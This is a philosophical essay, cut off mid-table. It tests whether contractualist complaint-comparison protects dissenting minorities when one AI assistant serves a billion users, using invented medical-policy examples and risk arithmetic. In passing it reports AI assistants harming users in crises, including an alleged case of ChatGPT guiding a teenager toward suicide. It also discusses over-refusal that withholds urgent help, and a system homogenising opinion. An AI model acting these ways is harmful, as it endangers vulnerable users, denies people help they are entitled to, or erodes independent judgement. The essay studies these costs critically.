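# The scale objection to protecting minorities by comparing individual complaints about global AI

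## What does comparing complaints promise a dissenting minority?

Contractualism is a theory of right and wrong that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out most fully in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It holds that people ought to treat one another in ways they could justify to each person affected. Its main rival among impartial moral theories is utilitarianism, according to which people should do whatever produces the most total well-being. The two theories differ most visibly over policies that give a little to many people and take a great deal from a few. A utilitarian adds up everyone's gains and losses, while a contractualist considers people one at a time and asks whether anyone has a stronger objection to the policy than anyone would have to some alternative.

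AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act on suitable goals and values, and some philosophers in the field have turned to contractualism to decide whose values those should be. One assistant may serve people who disagree about religion, medicine or politics, and its developers cannot follow everyone's values. The people whose considered values differ from the ones a shared policy follows are a *dissenting minority*. Contractualism compares individual complaints, so it appears to guarantee that small gains to the majority, however numerous, never add up to outweigh a serious burden on one member of the minority. The scale objection is that this guarantee fails for a system with billions of users, because almost every policy severely burdens someone, and the comparison then either forbids every policy or settles the matter arbitrarily.

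### How a principle passes or fails

Under Scanlon's formula, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* gives it, an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by principles that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". This test of *reasonable rejection* depends on what people could reasonably reject, not what they actually reject, so someone who objects out of spite or keeps quiet out of deference does not change what is right. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, denies that the word "reasonably" presupposes a moral verdict. A reasonable belief is one that the available evidence supports, and a reasonable rejection is likewise one for which a person has sufficient reason, given a specified range of considerations. The considerations that count are personal ones: how living under the principle would affect her,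 and the fact that other people have reasons of the same kind.

Testing a principle starts with asking what each person it would affect could object to on her own behalf. This objection is her *complaint*, and its strength can be compared with the strength of other people's. The same question is asked about every alternative principle. Complaints are then compared one person against one other, however many people stand on either side, which is called *pairwise comparison*. A person can reasonably reject the principle if some alternative would leave everyone with a weaker complaint than hers, but not if every alternative would leave somebody with a stronger one. Suikkanen (2004), in *What We Owe to Many*, condenses the procedure into a rule for choosing among acts: do the one whose most serious individual complaint is smallest. The rule is called here the *strongest-complaint rule*, and philosophers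 also know it as minimax complaint.

A complaint therefore doesn't give me a veto. Even if I intensely dislike a principle that burdens me, my objection gives way if every alternative puts a greater burden on someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from utilitarianism by pointing out that a reasonable person can withdraw an objection when she sees that someone else's is more pressing, but nobody can withdraw a pain. Contractualism resolves conflicts between people through such withdrawals, without adding anything up.

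Gerald Gaus, another philosopher in the social-contract tradition, gives each citizen a real veto. On his view, as Scanlon reports it, a moral rule for some area of life requires every citizen to have sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer it to having no rule. A single person who thinks the needy are undeserving can then block any duty to help them. Scanlon responds by asking what has become of respect for the needy. A religious minority might well want such a veto for itself, but would be less willing to give one to neighbours who thought the minority's needs unimportant.

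The *individualist restriction* allows into the comparison only the reasons that single persons have on their own account, never the sum of many persons' reasons. If a principle takes an hour from each of a thousand people, each may object to losing an hour, but none can object to losing a thousand hours, because nobody loses that much. The restriction rests on what the political philosopher John Rawls called the separateness of persons. It often makes sense for a person to accept a loss now for a larger gain later, because she receives the gain herself. When the gain goes to other people, it does not compensate her for the loss.

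Derek Parfit, a British philosopher who criticized Scanlon on these points, thought that Scanlon's view let stronger complaints override weaker ones too easily. Under what Parfit called the Greater Burden Claim, it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you when every alternative would burden others much more. In one of his cases, Grey could give an organ to White, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many. Most people think Grey may keep the organ, but the Greater Burden Claim seems to imply that he must give it up.

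Scanlon replies that people object to principles, and that a principle has effects beyond any single act it permits. Under a rule that sent each organ to whoever would gain most from it, White would lose his new organ as soon as a needier patient came along, and nobody could count on keeping their own. Scanlon thinks these reasons defeat the demand on Grey, although he allows that others may dispute this. Similarly, a member of a minority whom an AI system is allowed to press at every consultation has a complaint about living under that permission, as well as about the one consultation that went badly. But if the strength of a complaint includes the value of security, nobody can measure it in pain or years of life alone, and any numbers attached to it will rest on judgement.

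### One man against the audience

To show the appeal of comparing individual complaints, contractualists most often use Scanlon's Transmitter Room case. In Suikkanen's retelling, an engineer named Jones is looking after the broadcast of a World Cup final when a transmitter falls on him and gives him constant, painful electric shocks. Billions of people are watching, and the only way to free him is to cut the wires, which would take the match off the air for half an hour.

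Suppose, using an invented ratio, that Jones's half-hour of pain weighs as much as the disappointment of a million viewers. If a billion are watching, their combined disappointment outweighs his pain a thousand times over. Giving his pain more weight would only raise the number of viewers needed. As long as each viewer's disappointment counts for a fixed amount, a large enough audience would justify leaving Jones in pain. If we compare individual complaints instead, the size of the audience makes no difference. Jones's complaint against waiting is half an hour of severe pain, while the strongest complaint against cutting the wires is that one viewer misses half an hour of football. Suikkanen observes that nobody experiences the combined joy of billions, so nobody could tell Jones how disappointing it would be to go without it.

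Scanlon no longer explains the case this way. In his 2025 draft he calls strictly one-against-one comparison a mistake because it ignores the reasons of most of the people affected, which contractualism was supposed to respect. He keeps what he regards as the core of the individualist restriction, that a principle can be rejected only on the basis of a single individual's personal reason. His new account of the Transmitter Room depends on whether the viewers' reasons are relevant at all. The broadcaster has led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match and may have charged them for it, so the case resembles breaking a promise to help a third party in serious need. Relieving Jones's pain clearly justifies disappointing the viewers, so their claims on the company lapse and there are none left to add up. The number of viewers still matters when the company chooses an hour for routine maintenance,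 because maintenance does not cancel those claims.

Jones is rescued on either account, so the protection of people like him against many trivial gains looks fairly secure. This is so even though Scanlon concedes that he has no general theory of when a reason is relevant and that the question is broadly a moral one. The protection against many burdens that are smaller than the minority's but still serious is much less secure. The scale objection is aimed at the strict version, which compares complaints one to one, so that is the version to test first.

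Parfit raised a different doubt, about whether the individualist restriction explains even the cases it gets right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two of his examples. In the first, a woman, Blue, will suffer 100 days of pain and each of many other people will suffer 10, and a doctor can relieve either Blue or all the others. Most people would help Blue, and so would a contractualist, since her complaint is ten times as strong as anyone else's. In the second, everyone faces 100 days of pain, and the doctor can spare Blue all of hers or spare everyone, including Blue, 10 days each. Blue still has the strongest complaint, because the shared treatment would give her 90 fewer days of relief while giving each of the others only 10 more. Yet here it seems plainly wrong to give her everything. Parfit thinks we were moved in the first example by how badly off Blue would otherwise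 be, and he recommends dropping the restriction and giving stronger claims to people who are worse off.

That is a good objection to the restriction as a complete account of fair distribution, but Parfit's replacement may not help a dissenting minority much. A dissenter may be healthy and well off, and almost all of her burden may be that a system works against her convictions. Priority for the worse off then adds little to her claim, and without the restriction her neighbours can combine their claims against hers. So some of the restriction's benefit goes to people who are not otherwise disadvantaged.

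### A town with one medical assistant

An invented example makes the promise definite. A town of 1,000 people shares a single AI medical assistant. Ten residents refuse a certain treatment on religious grounds. The town is choosing among three policies for the assistant:

- **Policy A** presses everyone to accept the standard treatment.
- **Policy B** informs patients and respects a refusal. Consultations take longer, which is a slight nuisance to the 990 residents who would have accepted the treatment anyway.
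- **Policy C** declines medical questions altogether, so that everyone has to go elsewhere for answers.

The burdens below are stipulated, on a scale where a higher number means a heavier burden.

| Policy | Each of 10 dissenters | Each of 990 others | Total burden | Strongest complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: press | 30 | 0 | 300 | 30 |
| B: inform and respect | 0 | 1 | 990 | 1 |
| C: decline | 2 | 2 | 2,000 | 2 |

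Adding up the burdens favours Policy A. Its burdens total 300, with ten people carrying 30 each, which is less than a third of the total of the majority's small inconveniences under Policy B.

Comparing complaints favours Policy B. A dissenter can reasonably reject Policy A because she has a complaint of 30 against it, while B would leave nobody with a complaint stronger than 1. Residents can reasonably reject Policy C for the same reason, since each has a complaint of 2 against it. Each of the 990 has a genuine complaint of 1 against B, but none of them can insist on A or C, because A would leave somebody with a complaint of 30 and C would leave everybody with a complaint of 2. This result depends on the strength of the dissenters' complaints, not on their being dissenters or on their objection being religious. If every alternative to pressing them had put a burden of 40 on some other resident,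 their complaints of 30 would not have been strong enough to rule it out.

If the town had a million residents and a single dissenter, the strongest complaints would still be 30, 1 and 2, so the verdict would not change. It could change, however, with how the complaints are measured. An *ex post* complaint measures the burden by what in fact happens to the person. An *ex ante* complaint measures it by her prospects when the policy is chosen, with each possible harm discounted by its probability. The two measures agree here because every burden in the town is certain to fall on a known group, but they will not always agree. The figure of 30 also assumes that a religious objection counts at full strength, whereas Scanlon admits only generic reasons, those that anyone in a certain kind of situation would have.

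### Contractualist standards for AI

The leading case for bringing ideas of this kind to AI is *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), by the philosophers Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind and Geoff Keeling of Google. The paper criticizes two familiar views about what AI systems should aim at, namely following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling argue that both are incomplete because they give too little guidance to a system that works in many domains and answers to several parties at once. Telling the town's assistant to follow human intentions, for example, doesn't settle whether it should follow the patient's, the doctor's or the council's. Their deeper objection is that both views have the wrong kind of justification, because neither takes seriously the need to justify an AI system's operation to the people it affects, in societies whose members hold different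 beliefs about value.

Their alternative is to align AI with principles that emerge from fair processes. They claim that this would meet the standard of public justification, yield a fuller set of principles that can vary with context, and reveal kinds of misalignment that people had tended to miss. In his summary of the argument for a talk at Oxford in January 2025, Gabriel also emphasizes fair processes and does not mention comparing complaints in pairs.

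Suppose the town held a properly run ballot and chose Policy A by 990 votes to 10. On one understanding of a fair process, the vote would settle the matter. If a fair process must also answer each dissenter's claim, it needs a way to determine when a claim has been adequately answered, and the strongest-complaint rule is one candidate. So Gabriel and Keeling's case for justifying AI to everyone it affects does not by itself commit them to the rule that the scale objection attacks. Other papers come closer to Scanlon's wording. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that developers justify AI standards to each stakeholder on grounds that none can reasonably reject, while *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) treats that test as only one of several possible readings of the contractualist ideal.

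Dissatisfaction with current alignment methods is part of the motive for comparing complaints. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and constitutional AI, in which developers train a model on a written list of principles. They argue that where people reasonably disagree about morality, none of these methods makes a controversial output politically legitimate enough or provides good enough grounds for believing it correct.

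Another motive is the technology's global reach. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel considered aligning each system with the principles of justice of the society it serves, and found that this would only partly work. Societies differ in their conceptions of justice, and some conceptions are unacceptable. Even acceptable ones may be incompatible globally, and advanced AI may not divide neatly along national lines. So he looked for principles that people across the world could support from their different starting points. Seeking such principles means applying contractualism to billions of people rather than to a town of 1,000.

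Rawls's veil of ignorance is an older device from the same tradition, in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* recounts Gabriel's proposal to use it for AI also. Its effect on a small minority depends on how cautious the choosers are. Someone who might turn out to be any of the town's 1,000 residents has a 1 per cent chance of being a dissenter, so her expected burden is 0.3 under Policy A, 0.99 under B and 2 under C. She picks A if she goes by expected burden. Rawls gave his parties reasons to guard against the worst position, which here would lead them to B. Scanlon's test needs no assumption about attitudes to risk, at least when the burdens are certain, because the dissenter objects knowing who she is.

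Another approach is to merge everyone's idealised wishes. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had become more like the people they hope to be, in so far as those wishes converge. Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier for opposition to block a result than for support to produce one, so the proposal is not simple majority rule. But it produces a single combined volition, which leaves a dissenter no separate standing to ask for a justification. The idealising can also remove her objection in advance, if the extrapolation predicts that she would give up her religion if she knew more. Contractualism idealises too, since it imagines agreement among informed people, but it keeps each person's reasons separate and requires an answer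 to the dissenter that cites another person's stronger complaint.

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) shows how adding up benefits across people can harm a minority. In its model of AI assistance, an algorithm draws up a shortlist from a larger set of items, and a human who is somewhat unsure of her own preferences picks from it. Users belong to types with different tastes, and social welfare is the sum of the types' expected benefits, weighted by each type's share of the population. If there are two types with completely different preferences, and their shares are 0.99 and 0.01, maximising welfare aligns the algorithm wholly with the majority, to the minority's detriment. The paper offers this case in passing as an illustration, not as an experiment. When the stakes are of similar size on both sides, the majority prevails because its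 benefits get 99 times the weight.

Song and colleagues contrast welfare with a condition they call *uplift*, which requires every type of user to do better with the algorithm than without it. They prove that in some settings a slightly random algorithm achieves uplift where a more accurate one fails. Intuitively, an occasional item for the minority helps it a good deal and does the majority little harm, since majority users will mostly ignore it. If Policy C stands for life without the assistant, only Policy B achieves uplift in the town, because it is the only policy under which everybody does better than 2. But uplift gives each type a veto, and Song and colleagues note that in some cases no algorithm can satisfy it. Comparing complaints is less demanding, because it allows a type of user to end up worse off than without the system, as long as every alternative would give somebody else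 a stronger complaint.

The town has the same 99-to-1 split as the model. Under Policy B, the majority's burdens total 990. Adding up burdens would therefore spare the ten dissenters from Policy A only if each of their burdens exceeded 99, whereas comparing complaints would spare them if each exceeded 1.

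## Why does almost every policy of a global AI system severely burden someone?

In the town, Policy B won because it gave nobody more than a slight nuisance to complain about. The example left out accidents, which was reasonable for 1,000 people. If an assistant's medical advice kills one user in 100 million, a town of that size will very probably never see a death from it. The scale objection starts from the fact that the same rate makes at least one death almost certain among a billion users.

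### From a rare harm to a near certainty

Suppose a policy gives each user a small probability p of suffering some severe harm. Any one user escapes with probability 1 − p. If one user's luck has no bearing on another's, these probabilities multiply, and all N users escape with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them comes to harm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

When p is small, 1 − p is very nearly e^(−p), so the chance of at least one victim is very nearly 1 − e^(−Np). This approximation depends only on Np, the expected number of victims.

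Suppose p is 1 in 100 million. In the town, Np is 0.00001, and the chance that there is any victim at all is 1 in 100,000. The chance reaches one half at about 69 million users, where Np equals the natural logarithm of 2, roughly 0.693. At one billion users, Np is 10 and the chance is about 99.995 per cent.

Real systems have grown well past that halfway point. OpenAI's ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, according to company figures in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that it had more than 1.2 billion by December 2026. If p were 1 in 100 million for each user, the chance of at least one victim would have been 63 per cent in November 2023, 99.97 per cent in October 2025 and 99.9994 per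 cent in December 2026.

The value of p here is invented, but the conclusion depends little on it. To keep the chance of any victim among a billion users below 1 per cent, p would have to be under about 1 in 100 billion, and nobody could credibly promise that for a system that answers medical questions. The users don't have to be equally at risk either. If their probabilities differ, the sum of those probabilities replaces Np, and for a given sum, uneven risks make a victim slightly more likely.

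### The town's assistant with a billion users

In the global version of the example, the town's assistant has one billion users, ten million of whom refuse the treatment on religious grounds. Dissenters are still 1 per cent of the population, and each policy still puts the same burdens on the same kinds of people. The only addition is a small risk of death, which is the same for every user. A death counts as a total burden of 100.

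Under each policy, a patient occasionally dies, but for a different reason. Under Policy A, she has a fatal reaction to a treatment she would have put off if the assistant had not pressed her. Under Policy B, she waits too long because she has heard about the risks. Under Policy C, she gets no answer and doesn't realise that she needs a hospital.

| Policy | Each user's risk of death | Expected deaths, town of 1,000 | Expected deaths, one billion users | Total burden, one billion users | Strongest complaint once someone has died |
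|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: press | 1 in 100 million | 0.00001 | 10 | 300 million | 100 |
| B: inform and respect | 1 in 50 million | 0.00002 | 20 | 990 million | 100 |
| C: decline | 1 in 2 million | 0.0005 | 500 | 2,000 million | 100 |

Each person faces no more danger than she would have in the town. There, even Policy C had only a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing anyone, so leaving deaths out made no practical difference. Among a billion people, deaths are almost certain under every policy. If complaints are measured ex post, by what actually happens to people, the strongest complaint is therefore 100 under every policy, whereas in the town it was 30 under A, 1 under B and 2 under C. Critics argue that because the strongest complaints are now equal, comparing complaints must either rule out every policy, a result known as moral gridlock, or leave the choice among them arbitrary.

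Deaths add only 1,000 to the burdens of Policy A, 2,000 to those of B and 50,000 to those of C, too little to change the rounded totals. Counting each death as a burden of a million would raise the totals to 310 million, 1,010 million and 2,500 million without changing their order. So the deaths barely matter to someone who adds up burdens, but they determine the strongest complaint under all three policies.

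Policy C severely burdens someone only if failures to help count as burdens. The assistant kills nobody by keeping quiet. The 500 die of their illnesses, and some of them would have died if the assistant had never been built. But comparing complaints means asking how each person would fare under each policy, so a woman who would have lived if the assistant had answered can object to its silence. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also counts failures to help. *Claude's Constitution*, its description of how the models should think and behave, tells them never to assume that an unhelpful response is automatically safe.

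### When one system makes the same mistake everywhere

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the harms are independent. Harms from allergies and badly described symptoms are nearly independent, because harm to one patient doesn't make harm to another more likely. Harms from a fault in the model are not, because every user is talking to a copy of the same system.

Suppose that all of Policy A's risk came from a 1 per cent chance that the model contains a fault that would kill 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths would still be ten and each user's risk would still be 1 in 100 million, but there would be a 99 per cent chance that nobody died. In the most extreme case, where either every user dies or none does, the chance that anyone dies equals each user's risk, p, however many users there are. In general, the chance of at least one death lies between p and Np (or between p and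 1, if Np is greater than 1), depending on how closely the harms are linked.

A large population therefore doesn't guarantee a victim by itself. But a policy escapes the scale objection only if shared faults account for nearly all of its risk. If they accounted for nine-tenths, the remaining tenth would still give a billion users an Np of 1, and so a 63 per cent chance of at least one victim. A medical assistant used by people with different bodies, families and hospitals is bound to carry some risk that isn't shared. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges a long tail of situations that appear only at scale and that no training process can fully cover.

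Shared faults still occur, and each one harms many people at once. OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5, then the model behind ChatGPT, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the earlier version behaved as the company wanted in 27 per cent of them and the updated version in 92 per cent, as judged by automated grading. The company had picked conversations likely to produce bad answers, so neither figure describes ordinary use. But everyone who relies on a default model is exposed to such a weakness until the developer replaces the model.

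### Opposite mistakes in a crisis

The same publication shows how many people could lose a great deal from a badly chosen policy. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week about 0.15 per cent of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts these groups at 1.2 million and 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users. The same shares of 1.2 billion users would be 1.8 million and 840,000 people. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, and the two groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people twice.

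These counts cover people who seem to be in crisis, whether or not ChatGPT has harmed them. An assistant can fail them in opposite ways. It can give a suicidal person what she asks for. The Australian Psychological Society reports one family's allegation that ChatGPT guided their teenage son to take his own life. It can also turn away someone who has nobody else to talk to.

The Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should behave, treats listing painless methods of suicide as a violation. It also treats as a violation answering someone who says she may kill herself with a cheerful remark about all there is to live for, or with a disclaimer that the model is not a therapist, advice to find one and the name of a helpline. The reply that OpenAI approves also gives helplines, but it begins with sympathy for what she is going through. The model must never change the subject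 or quit the conversation. A good response can often avoid both kinds of mistake, as OpenAI wants, but the model has to choose its words while, as OpenAI admits, rarely knowing the user's full situation or intentions.

Somebody might ask an AI system how many of a certain tablet would be fatal. The sender could be a parent whose child has just swallowed some, or someone planning her own death. A full answer may endanger the suicidal sender, and a refusal may delay the parent in getting help. A reply that leads with the emergency number is better for both of them than either extreme. Even so, some parents will give up when they don't get a figure, and some suicidal people will still find what they need in the reply. With enough senders, each of these rare outcomes will happen to somebody.

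Better detection would help, but it can't remove the conflict. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a detector recognised 90 per cent of the 1.8 million people at risk in a week and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else. It would miss 180,000 people and raise about 12 million false alarms. A more sensitive detector that caught 99 per cent but wrongly flagged 5 per cent of everyone else would miss 18,000 people and raise about 60 million false alarms. Most of those 60 million would only see a helpline number they didn't need, but a few would be parents who needed an answer at once.

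The evidence on the two sides is not equally good. OpenAI's automated grading put the updated GPT-5 at 91 per cent compliance on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent, but that score combines every kind of failure, and OpenAI doesn't report how many gave too much help and how many gave too little. The belief that refusals sometimes lead to deaths rests mainly on reasoning about who is asking. But even if being turned away led to the death of only one in a million of those 1.8 million people, the expected toll would be nearly two deaths a week.

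Experts disagree about the right response even when they can see the whole conversation. More than 170 clinicians contributed to OpenAI's work, and those who rated responses agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a response was desirable. Any policy the company adopts will therefore produce some responses that some competent clinicians think wrong. These matters are also a significant part of how people use the product. In The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, describes users moving over the past year into subjects that include health.

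### One answer for everyone who might ask

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like *policies* than individual choices", because many people with different needs and intentions send Claude the same message. It recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending the message and asking which response would be best for all the people who might plausibly have sent it.

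Anthropic gives the example of a user asking which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined. Most people who ask are curious or want to stay safe, the information is easy to find, and it helps a malicious user little, so Claude may explain what not to mix. Claude should be more hesitant if the user asks for step-by-step instructions. Anthropic adds that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one in a million senders could use the answer to hurt people, while other tasks are acceptable even if most senders mean harm, because the damage they could do is small.

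An imagined crowd of 1,000 users is the same size as the town, so it too will usually miss very rare harms. If one sender in 100 million will die because of an answer, the crowd has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including her. Anthropic's mention of one in a million shows that it also has rarer cases in mind, at least where the harm is to other people. Still, choosing for everyone who might send a message doesn't commit a developer to the strongest-complaint rule. Anthropic also tells Claude to consider how probable a harm is and how many people it would affect, whereas contractualists who compare single complaints leave out the number of people.

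Under Anthropic's strictest rules, Claude must never help with certain things, such as weapons capable of mass casualties, whatever reasons a user gives. Anthropic concedes that treating these limits as uncrossable may sometimes be a mistake, and it accepts that Claude will act wrongly in a small number of edge cases because it thinks the reliability is worth it. It doesn't say that anyone would be severely burdened in those cases, but at a global scale that would be hard to rule out.

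OpenAI also considers scale in its Model Spec, focusing more on what people may discuss. It tells its models not to avoid or censor topics in ways that could shut out some viewpoints from public life "if repeated at scale". Refusing to discuss an unpopular religious view with one person is an inconvenience, but refusing everyone who asks could keep the view out of public discussion. OpenAI also concedes that its default behaviours won't work for all users and contexts.

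The claim that almost every policy severely burdens someone is plausible for rules about medicine, crises and dangerous information, and for any complete policy that includes such rules. It is much less plausible for other rules considered one at a time. A rule about the length of replies, for example, may never seriously harm anyone, and a user who dislikes it can usually ask for something different. Anthropic observes that most of Claude's work is coding, writing and analysis, where helping the user seldom conflicts with Claude's other aims.

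### Bad luck and known victims

In the billion-user example, every user runs the same risk of dying under Policy A, and nobody can say beforehand which ten will. But the burden of 30 predictably falls on the ten million users who refuse the treatment on religious grounds, because the assistant presses them to accept it.

In a larger population, a rare fatal accident goes from unlikely to nearly certain under all three policies. The pressure on dissenters was already certain in the town, so growth only increases the number of people who suffer it. Policy B removes that pressure at either size, but no available policy removes the deaths. Scale therefore makes it nearly certain that someone will suffer badly by chance whatever the developer does, but it doesn't force the developer to put a severe burden on a recognisable minority.

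Even an ordinary default can impose a predictable burden. OpenAI tells its models to assume, when a request is ambiguous, that the user's goals and preferences resemble those of "an average, reasonable human being". This saves most people from tiresome questions but mainly burdens people whose values are unusual. Because explicit instructions override the assumption, often the only burden is that these users have to explain themselves repeatedly. Anthropic worries about a less visible effect, that a system talking to so many people could nudge them towards its own views and make opinion more uniform.

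Many real burdens are partly predictable. People who are thinking of suicide make up a small share of ChatGPT's users but carry most of the risk from a badly judged reply about suicide, although nobody knows which of them will die. The assumption that all users of the medical assistant are in equal danger hides such differences. Policy C's deaths would probably be concentrated among people with no doctor to turn to. If that group numbered ten million and included all 500 expected deaths, each member would face a risk of 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 2 million.

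How well a developer can predict a burden also depends on what it has investigated. Two months after publishing its figures on users in crisis, OpenAI announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), reasoning that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. Before a company looks into such differences, harm to a vulnerable group can look like scattered bad luck. Once it has estimated the group's size and learned to recognise its members, it can often foresee whom a policy change will endanger.

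## Does comparing complaints then forbid every option?

Among the medical assistant's billion users, somebody almost certainly dies under each of the three policies. One version of the scale objection concludes that contractualists must therefore forbid all three:

1. A policy is permissible only if nobody could reasonably reject it.
2. Anyone whom a policy burdens severely could reasonably reject it.
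3. At global scale, every available policy severely burdens somebody.
4. So for every available policy there is somebody who could reasonably reject it, and no policy is permissible.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 is Scanlon's test, and premise 3 is plausible for any complete policy that covers medicine or people in crisis. Premise 2 is doubtful because it lets a person reject a policy without considering how the alternatives would affect anyone else.

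### From infinite costs to gridlock

The difficulty first came up in economics. In *Trying to Value a Life*, the British philosopher John Broome (1978) examined a common way of evaluating government projects. Officials ask each person who would lose from a project what is the smallest payment that would fully compensate her, and each person who would gain what is the most she would pay to have it. If the gains exceed the losses, the gainers can compensate the losers and nobody ends up worse off. But no payment can compensate someone for her immediate death, because money is no use to her afterwards. A project that kills one person therefore has an infinite cost and fails the test, even if it spares millions of people great suffering.

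The economist E. J. Mishan had tried to avoid this by pricing the risk of death instead. Governments seldom know in advance whom a project will kill, and people will accept a modest sum for a slightly higher risk. Broome thought this took unfair advantage of their ignorance. If nobody bothers to ask for compensation for a one in ten million chance of death, a country of fifty million people could kill five of them at random and record no cost. In another of his examples, a computer has put the names of the future victims in a sealed box. Officials may approve the project if they leave the box shut, but would have to reject it if they opened the box. Broome concluded that the correct valuation is the one made when a project's effects are settled.

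He did not conclude that every project that kills someone is wrong. Passing the compensation test shows that a project is good, provided the compensation is paid, but failing it doesn't show whether the project is good or bad. No number of roses would make up for a serious loss either, and nobody would reject a project for that reason. A contractualist cannot answer in quite this way, because an act that fails Scanlon's test is wrong. The compensation test compares each person's position with her earlier one, so a project fails if it leaves even one loser uncompensated. Scanlon's test helps the contractualist here because it compares a policy with its alternatives, including leaving things as they are.

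Elizabeth Ashford (2003) raised a related problem for Scanlon in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*. She argued that contractualist duties to people in need are currently not significantly less demanding than utilitarian ones. If the world improved, she argued, a plausible utilitarianism would become considerably less demanding, but a central feature of contractualism would keep its demands extreme in any state of the world we could realistically reach.

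In 2012 the Stanford legal scholar Barbara Fried made this point about ordinary risks in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* She agrees with Ashford that Scanlon is committed to measuring complaints ex post, as if each person could foresee how a principle will turn out for her. Few people would volunteer for certain death so that others could avoid chicken pox or have a new bridge to ease traffic. Whoever is going to die will therefore reject the principle, so somebody could veto virtually every act. Fried calls this *moral gridlock* and credits the phrase to Broome, although the pages of his article that she cites describe the problem without using the phrase.

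### Driving

Driving is the standard example, since somebody is certain to die if enough people make enough trips. The philosopher James Lenman suggested that this matters more to a government setting speed limits than to a person deciding whether to go for a drive, because the government imposes small risks on so many people that some harm is statistically certain. Fried replies that the conduct and the risk are identical in both cases, so the verdict can't depend on whether we describe one trip or all of them. If she is right, a developer can't defend its assistant's medical policy by pointing out that a single answer is very unlikely to kill anyone.

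Someone killed by a car has a much stronger complaint than someone who has to do without one. Comparing complaints therefore seems to require a ban on driving, and Scanlon recognized that the same reasoning threatens many other ordinary activities. He thought such a strict standard "too confining" and proposed to permit risky activities if people take reasonable precautions. In Fried's view, this gives up what the individualist restriction was supposed to secure, because small benefits to many people can then justify serious harm to a few.

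She uses a sports stadium to show why the word "reasonable" doesn't help. If the builders spend $1 million on safety, they can expect four passers-by to die. Spending $10 million lowers that to two and $50 billion to one, but no sum lowers it to zero. If the builders must keep spending as long as it saves anyone, they will never build the stadium, but if they may stop earlier, somebody has decided how much money a life is worth.

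Fried concludes that refusing to add up benefits and burdens is workable only for rare cases, such as runaway trolleys and engineers trapped under transmitters. Society could accept letting five people die rather than killing one if it hardly ever faced the choice, but not if the choice came up as often as road accidents do. Most useful activities put somebody at risk, so people's freedom to act always has to be traded against other people's freedom from harm. She also doesn't think it would help to judge people's prospects in advance, because she thinks this usually leads back to adding up.

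### Why one option always survives

Fried's own statement of the rule includes a condition that premise 2 omits, and this condition makes strict gridlock impossible. The person whom a principle harms most may reject it if the harm is serious in absolute terms and *if some alternative's worst outcome is less bad*.

Let S(x) be the strength of the strongest complaint against option x. Somebody can reject x only if some other option y has a smaller S(y). In any finite list of options, at least one has the lowest S, so nobody can reject it, however many users there are.

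In the billion-user example, S is 100 under all three policies. A patient who dies under Policy A has as serious a complaint as anybody could have, but somebody else would have an equally serious complaint under Policy B or C. She therefore cannot reject A, and for the same reason the patients who die under B and C cannot reject those policies. So all three are permissible, even if the choice among them is arbitrary.

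A ban on driving is itself an option, so comparing complaints doesn't forbid every option here either. If a ban would cause nothing worse than inconvenience, then driving is forbidden and the ban is allowed. If some people would die because no ambulance reached them, the strongest complaint against the ban is also 100, and the ban loses its advantage. Fried's claim that contractualism would rule out all action is therefore too strong, but the strongest-complaint rule does forbid a fatal activity whenever doing without it would hurt nobody badly.

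Comparing individual complaints still has implications that are hard to accept. Suppose a developer adds a feature that writes birthday verses. A billion people enjoy it slightly, but a freak chain of events leads from it to one person's death. Her complaint against releasing the feature is far stronger than anyone's complaint against withholding it, which is only mild disappointment, so the rule forbids the release. It would also forbid many amusements that people take for granted. Defenders of the rule must either accept these prohibitions or measure complaints differently.

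One of the proof's two conditions is that the list of options is finite. If the stadium's builders could always make it a little safer by spending another dollar, every budget would be worse than a slightly larger one, and none would be best. But real budgets have limits, and a developer can consider only a finite number of policies.

The other condition is that a person's complaint against an option has one fixed strength. This fails if we measure her complaint by what she would lose relative to whichever alternative we happen to be discussing. Suppose three people carry these burdens:

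| Option | Ann | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 0 |

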